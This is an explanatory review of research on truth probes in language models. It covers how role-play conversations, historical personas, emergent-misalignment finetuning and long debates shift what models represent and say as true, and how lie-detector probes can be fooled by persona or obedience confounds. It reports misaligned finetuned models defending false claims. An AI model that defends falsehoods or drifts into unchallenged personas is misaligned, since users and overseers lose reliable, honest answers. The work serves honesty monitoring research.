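The researchers fitted their first direction to questions with no conversation before them. They then tested it on a scripted conversation in which the user announced that it was opposite day and the model replied that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica. After a few such exchanges, wrong answers to science questions scored higher on the direction than right ones. The direction may have reflected which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore fitted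 a new direction to questions asked both with and without the opposite-day script, so that it would mark the right answer in either case.

They then gave Gemma two prewritten conversations, with the model's lines presented as Gemma's own. In one, which came from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for general questions, such as the one about sound, stayed roughly the same throughout, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), became negative. The table shows the percentage of questions that Gemma answered correctly.

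| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

On opposite day, Gemma's answers to general questions changed, but the new direction still marked the right answers, as intended. In the two conversations, Gemma's answers and the answers the direction marked as right changed together. The same happened when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation in reply to nearly the same user messages.

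In a scripted debate, two copies of Gemma argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was taking. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to role-play rather than a change in the model's knowledge or beliefs. That is the natural reading, because otherwise the model's beliefs would have to change every time the other side spoke.

When the user asked for a story and the model's reply contained one, the effect was much smaller than in the conversations. A story about a civilization inside the sun hardly moved the direction, and one in which a language model with Gemma's own name becomes conscious moved it somewhat more. A request for a story marks what follows as fiction, as the prefix "In the Holmes stories" does, whereas the conversations contain no such sign.

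The change is also partly reversible. At the end of the chakra conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user asks for a review of the conversation and the model criticizes its own claims. The margin for chakra questions moved back towards the right answers but stayed below zero. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts got worse, although Gemma still answered 94.8 percent of those questions correctly.

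The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma behaved much like the larger one, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed. Qwen3-14B also inverted on opposite day, but it got only 52.2 percent of the consciousness questions right to begin with, so the researchers couldn't use it for the conversations.

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few conversations and few concepts, and that they don't know the mechanism. Asking a question may also change the role the model is playing. They read the activations after the answer was already there, so they can't easily show that the direction influences what the model says. They did steer the model along a different direction, fitted to activations from just before the answer to predict "Yes" or "No". Without a conversation, pushing towards "Yes" made that answer more likely. After the chakra conversation, the same push made "Yes"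 less likely on chakra questions, but the effect didn't reverse on the questions about consciousness.

The choice of topics is another weakness. "No" counts as the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?", but people dispute the answer, and a model may have learned its own as part of the assistant's character. Gemma also got more than a fifth of the chakra questions wrong before the conversation began. The stability of general facts doesn't favour either form of the persona view, because a character who believes in chakras would normally still agree that sound can't cross a vacuum.

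### Historical figures and the beliefs of their time

Sturgeon and colleagues studied roles whose mistaken beliefs are easier to identify. Their 15 personas were ten historical people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five types of person, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they wrote 120 claims that are false today but that the persona would probably have believed. One of the claims for Darwin is that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They compared these with 120 false claims on similar topics that the persona would also have rejected. Since both sets are false, truth alone can't explain a difference between them.

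They changed Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller Qwen3-8B in five ways:

- a system prompt that described the character
- up to 32 questions and answers containing facts from the character's life, without the name
- finetuning on 300 answers in character
- character training, which teaches a model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's voice and worldview, and then finetunes it on self-descriptions
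- finetuning on bad medical advice, which produces emergent misalignment instead of a historical persona

The researchers placed each claim in the user's message and applied the truth probe to the activations at the end of the claim. They rescaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

They also adapted two of Slocum and colleagues' tests of implanted beliefs. After inserting a claim as if the model had said it, they either replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" or asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama.

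| Training | Rise in truth score | Defended the claim (%) | Reasoned from the claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on a persona | 0.05 | 14 | 35 |
| Character training | – | 62 | 70 |
| Finetuning on bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56 | 82 |

The first two rows concern claims that the persona would have believed. The third row's score covers statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while its behavioural figures cover 13 kinds of false statement. The paper also gives a figure of 0.124 for character training, but this measures how much more the persona's beliefs moved than the other false claims did, so it doesn't belong in the same column.

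The small rise after persona finetuning occurred even though the model had adopted the role. It answered questions about its identity in character 98 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent with a system prompt. With the biographical facts, Llama took on the right identity only half the time, even when given 32 of them, so we can infer less about role-play from that method's weak internal effect.

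The persona-finetuned model often withdrew a claim without leaving the role. It defended 65 percent of the claims that were true both in the persona's time and today, so it wasn't giving in to every challenge. Within each persona, it was also somewhat more likely to defend claims that the probe scored as truer. The correlation was only 0.21, but it suggests the probe measures something related to behaviour.

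### Claims that are spared without rising

The paper reports that every method selectively "protects" the persona's beliefs, which seems to contradict the conclusion that role-play changes little inside the model. The table resolves most of the conflict by showing how the probe's unrescaled scores changed in Llama.

| Kind of statement | System prompt | Persona finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, true in any era | −2.38 | −2.55 |
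| True, and accepted at the time | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| False, and rejected at the time | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| False, but believed at the time | −0.91 | −0.07 |

All the scores fell, even those of simple facts, so most of the fall can't be disbelief. Chat formatting alone shifts a probe's scores. The protection gap is the change in score for the persona's false beliefs minus the change for the other false claims. For persona finetuning it is −0.07 − (−1.67) = 1.60. The persona's false beliefs gained only relative to the other false claims, whose scores fell much further.

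The units also differ, since the gap of 1.60 is in raw probe scores and the rise of 0.05 is on a scale from 0 to 1. When Sturgeon and colleagues expressed the gap for persona finetuning on a similar scale, it was only 0.08 at the same layer. At a deeper layer, with a probe retrained on the finetuned model, it was −0.03, so the protection had disappeared. Character training still produced a gap of 0.20 by that measure. After persona finetuning, the persona's beliefs scored 0.43 in Llama, about half the score of claims that were true (0.86).

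The raw scores in the table also call for caution because they come from layer 30, and the probe, trained on plain text, fell to chance in Llama's chat format at layers 24 to 30. It worked well at layer 56, where the gaps for all the persona methods were also positive. The protection is also only partly specific to the character. With 32 biographical facts about the right person, the gap at layer 30 was 0.88, compared with 0.67 for facts about the other personas and about a third of a point for neutral facts from an encyclopedia. In Qwen3-8B, however, only facts about the right person produced a positive gap.

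### Why bad medical advice moved the scores further

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona finetuning points the model at a character it already contains, as the persona selection model proposes, whereas misalignment training changes the model's worldview. The probes' truth directions are consistent with this. The directions from before and after persona finetuning had a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For misalignment training, the similarity was 0.58. The rotation from misalignment training didn't create the rise, because the original model's probe found an even larger one.

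The training data suggest a more specific explanation. The persona examples were replies to questions such as "What is a smell that takes you back somewhere?", with a system prompt that named the character. Few of them would have taught the model that the aether exists, and the model could attribute any false claims to the named character, which it could not do with bad medical advice that came with no such character. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues found that conversations in which a model was told to pretend left it with no lasting belief.

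But false statements in the training data can't be the only cause. The researchers also finetuned Qwen2.5-14B on insecure code, which contains no claims about history, and its truth score for denials of atrocities rose by 0.23, while its scores for statements in favour of betrayal and of AI dominance over humans fell by about a third of a point. If the model had simply taken on an evil character's worldview, those scores should have risen too.

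The amount of training explains little of the difference in Llama. When both kinds of finetuning used 7,049 examples, the rise was 0.44 for bad medical advice and 0.17 for the persona of Ada Lovelace, and the first model defended its claims 46 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the second. (With 4,000 examples in Qwen3-8B, neither rise exceeded 0.07.)

Comparing 0.05 with 0.28 also exaggerates the contrast, because 0.28 comes from the two categories that changed most. Llama's truth scores rose by about 0.11 on average across all 13 categories, and by 0.01 for ordinary facts. The misaligned models still defended false statements at high rates in every category, including ordinary facts such as which country Paris is the capital of. Some of this behavior therefore occurred without a matching rise in truth scores.

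### Comparing the two studies

Gemma's truth direction inverted during a conversation, while Llama's barely moved when it took on a historical role. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | Gemma's conversations | Historical personas |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | The model's consciousness, chakras | Outdated science, medicine and history |
| Source of the role | Several exchanges in which the model already speaks in the role | A description, biographical facts or finetuning |
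| Position of the probe | "Yes" or "No" in the model's own reply | End of a claim in the user's message |
| Probe's training data | General questions, with and without opposite day | Plain true and false statements |
| Main model | Gemma 3 27B | Llama-3.3-70B |

Context length alone does not explain the difference. Long stories had little effect on Gemma, and in the debate the direction changed from one turn to the next. Unlike the stories, the conversations contained a record of the model itself arguing for the claims. Model size would predict the opposite result, since the larger Gemma models changed more than the smallest one, and Llama is larger still.

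The probe's position in the conversation could matter a great deal. A model playing Darwin can assess a claim in the user's message without endorsing it, but when it replies "Yes", it is answering in character. Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results didn't change significantly when they moved the claims to the model's turn, but the model still hadn't generated those claims itself.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested replies that models had written in character. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B short prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther", and collected 8,916 answers, half of them from the ordinary assistant. They kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly. Then they placed the true and false answers after the same persona prompt and tested whether probes could still tell them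 apart. Their new probe scored an AUROC of 0.976 on Llama and at least 0.900 on both Gemma models.

When the same Gemma model whose truth direction inverted in a long conversation played a flat-earther, a probe could still distinguish true from false, even though it read the model's own turn. The choice of model and the position of the probe are therefore less likely to fully explain the inversion. The most likely remaining causes are the topic, the earlier conversation that established the role, and how the researchers fitted the direction. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges, and they note that models tend to drift into such personas over long conversations. Replaying the chakra conversation with their probe, and holding an equally long conversation with a convinced believer in the aether, would separate these causes.

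### Do the probes measure belief?

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) objected that truth probes may track something other than belief, and their objection applies to all of this work. As Marks and Tegmark report it, earlier probes failed on statements containing "not", and a probe that handles those statements might still respond to whether a claim is commonly believed or easy to verify. Marks and Tegmark accept that they can't rule out those alternatives because all their statements were simple and uncontroversial.

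Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, reply that the problem with negation comes from weak models, not from the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on question answering. When the researchers replaced that model's weights with random ones, the probes did little better than chance, so the truth signal comes from training. But the researchers set a low bar for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level.

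The historical claims offer some evidence that the truth probe doesn't measure how widely a claim has been believed. If it did, a once-accepted claim, such as the existence of the aether, should score higher than one that nobody in Darwin's day accepted. Before any role-play, the two kinds of claim scored about the same. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a second probe that told them apart with 95 percent accuracy, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. Llama therefore represents what the people of an era believed separately from what the truth probe measures.

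The objection is correct for many other probes. Von Klinski and colleagues built tests in which the true answer is the less likely one, contradicts the persona's private belief, or breaks an instruction. For the instruction test, the user might ask for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, so that the wrong answer "[11]" follows the instruction and the right answer "(13)" breaks it. The table gives the AUROC of five probes on Llama.

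| Training data for the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same kind of statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
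| The new probe: statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the first column, a probe can score well just by detecting the persona prompt, because the false answers always follow it. This doesn't work in the second column, where two probes fall below chance. In the third column, the four older probes mostly scored the obedient answer higher than the true one. Researchers using the "Did you lie?" probe could have concluded that role-play reverses what Llama treats as true, while the new probe shows almost no effect on the same answers.

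The new probe's perfect score in the last column is weaker evidence than its success with the personas, because the researchers designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. Still, they define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the assistant consistently says, and they discarded every question the assistant got wrong, so the truth and the assistant's opinion never differ in their data. A defender of the strong persona view could argue that the probe detects what the assistant would say, even while another character is speaking. Questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong would test this, because a probe for the assistant's opinion should mark the assistant's false answers as true.

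A model may represent truth along several directions rather than one. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) looked for sets of up to five perpendicular directions, any mixture of which would change a model's verdict on a statement. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, such mixtures changed at least 97 percent of the answers. If truth has several directions, one could reverse during a conversation while others stay the same. However, the models in this experiment could answer only "Yes" for true or "No" for false, so a direction that merely favours the word "Yes" would also pass the test.

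### Answers that shift as the context grows

A model's answers can also change when nobody assigns it a character. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7 percent of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9 percent. GPT-5 changed 72.7 percent when another model used facts to persuade it.

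Reading had a smaller effect. After the models read long political texts, the share of political questions on which they changed position ranged from 6.7 percent for GPT-OSS-120B to 27.2 percent for Grok 4. They generally moved towards the politics of the text. Their positions changed less when they did their own research on the same topics, perhaps because the research software kept short summaries instead of whole documents.

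The researchers also gave models tasks in which each choice of tool implied a position. After debate, GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6 percent of cases. Under persuasion, its stated positions changed within the first few rounds, while its choices kept changing as the conversation got longer. For part of a conversation, then, a model's stated position can differ from the one its choices imply.

To find out whether information in the texts caused the shift, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most closely related to each question. In this smaller test, the share of cases in which Grok 4 shifted after reading conservative texts stayed between 83 and 90 percent, even with 200 sentences removed. They conclude that the overall framing matters more than specific facts. But the texts could be up to 80,000 words long, so much relevant material may have remained, and similarity of wording is a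 rough guide to which sentences contain an argument.

Most of these questions have no agreed right answer, and changing one's position after hearing a good argument can be reasonable. Geng and colleagues also told each model to take a side, so its later answers may continue that role, as Gemma's did when it argued about consciousness. They measured only what the models said and did, which can't separate persuasion from role-play. Asking again in a new conversation wouldn't help either, because the weights haven't changed and both effects would disappear. A better test would be to ask the model, in the same conversation, to drop its assigned side and answer for itself, and to compare its activations before and after.
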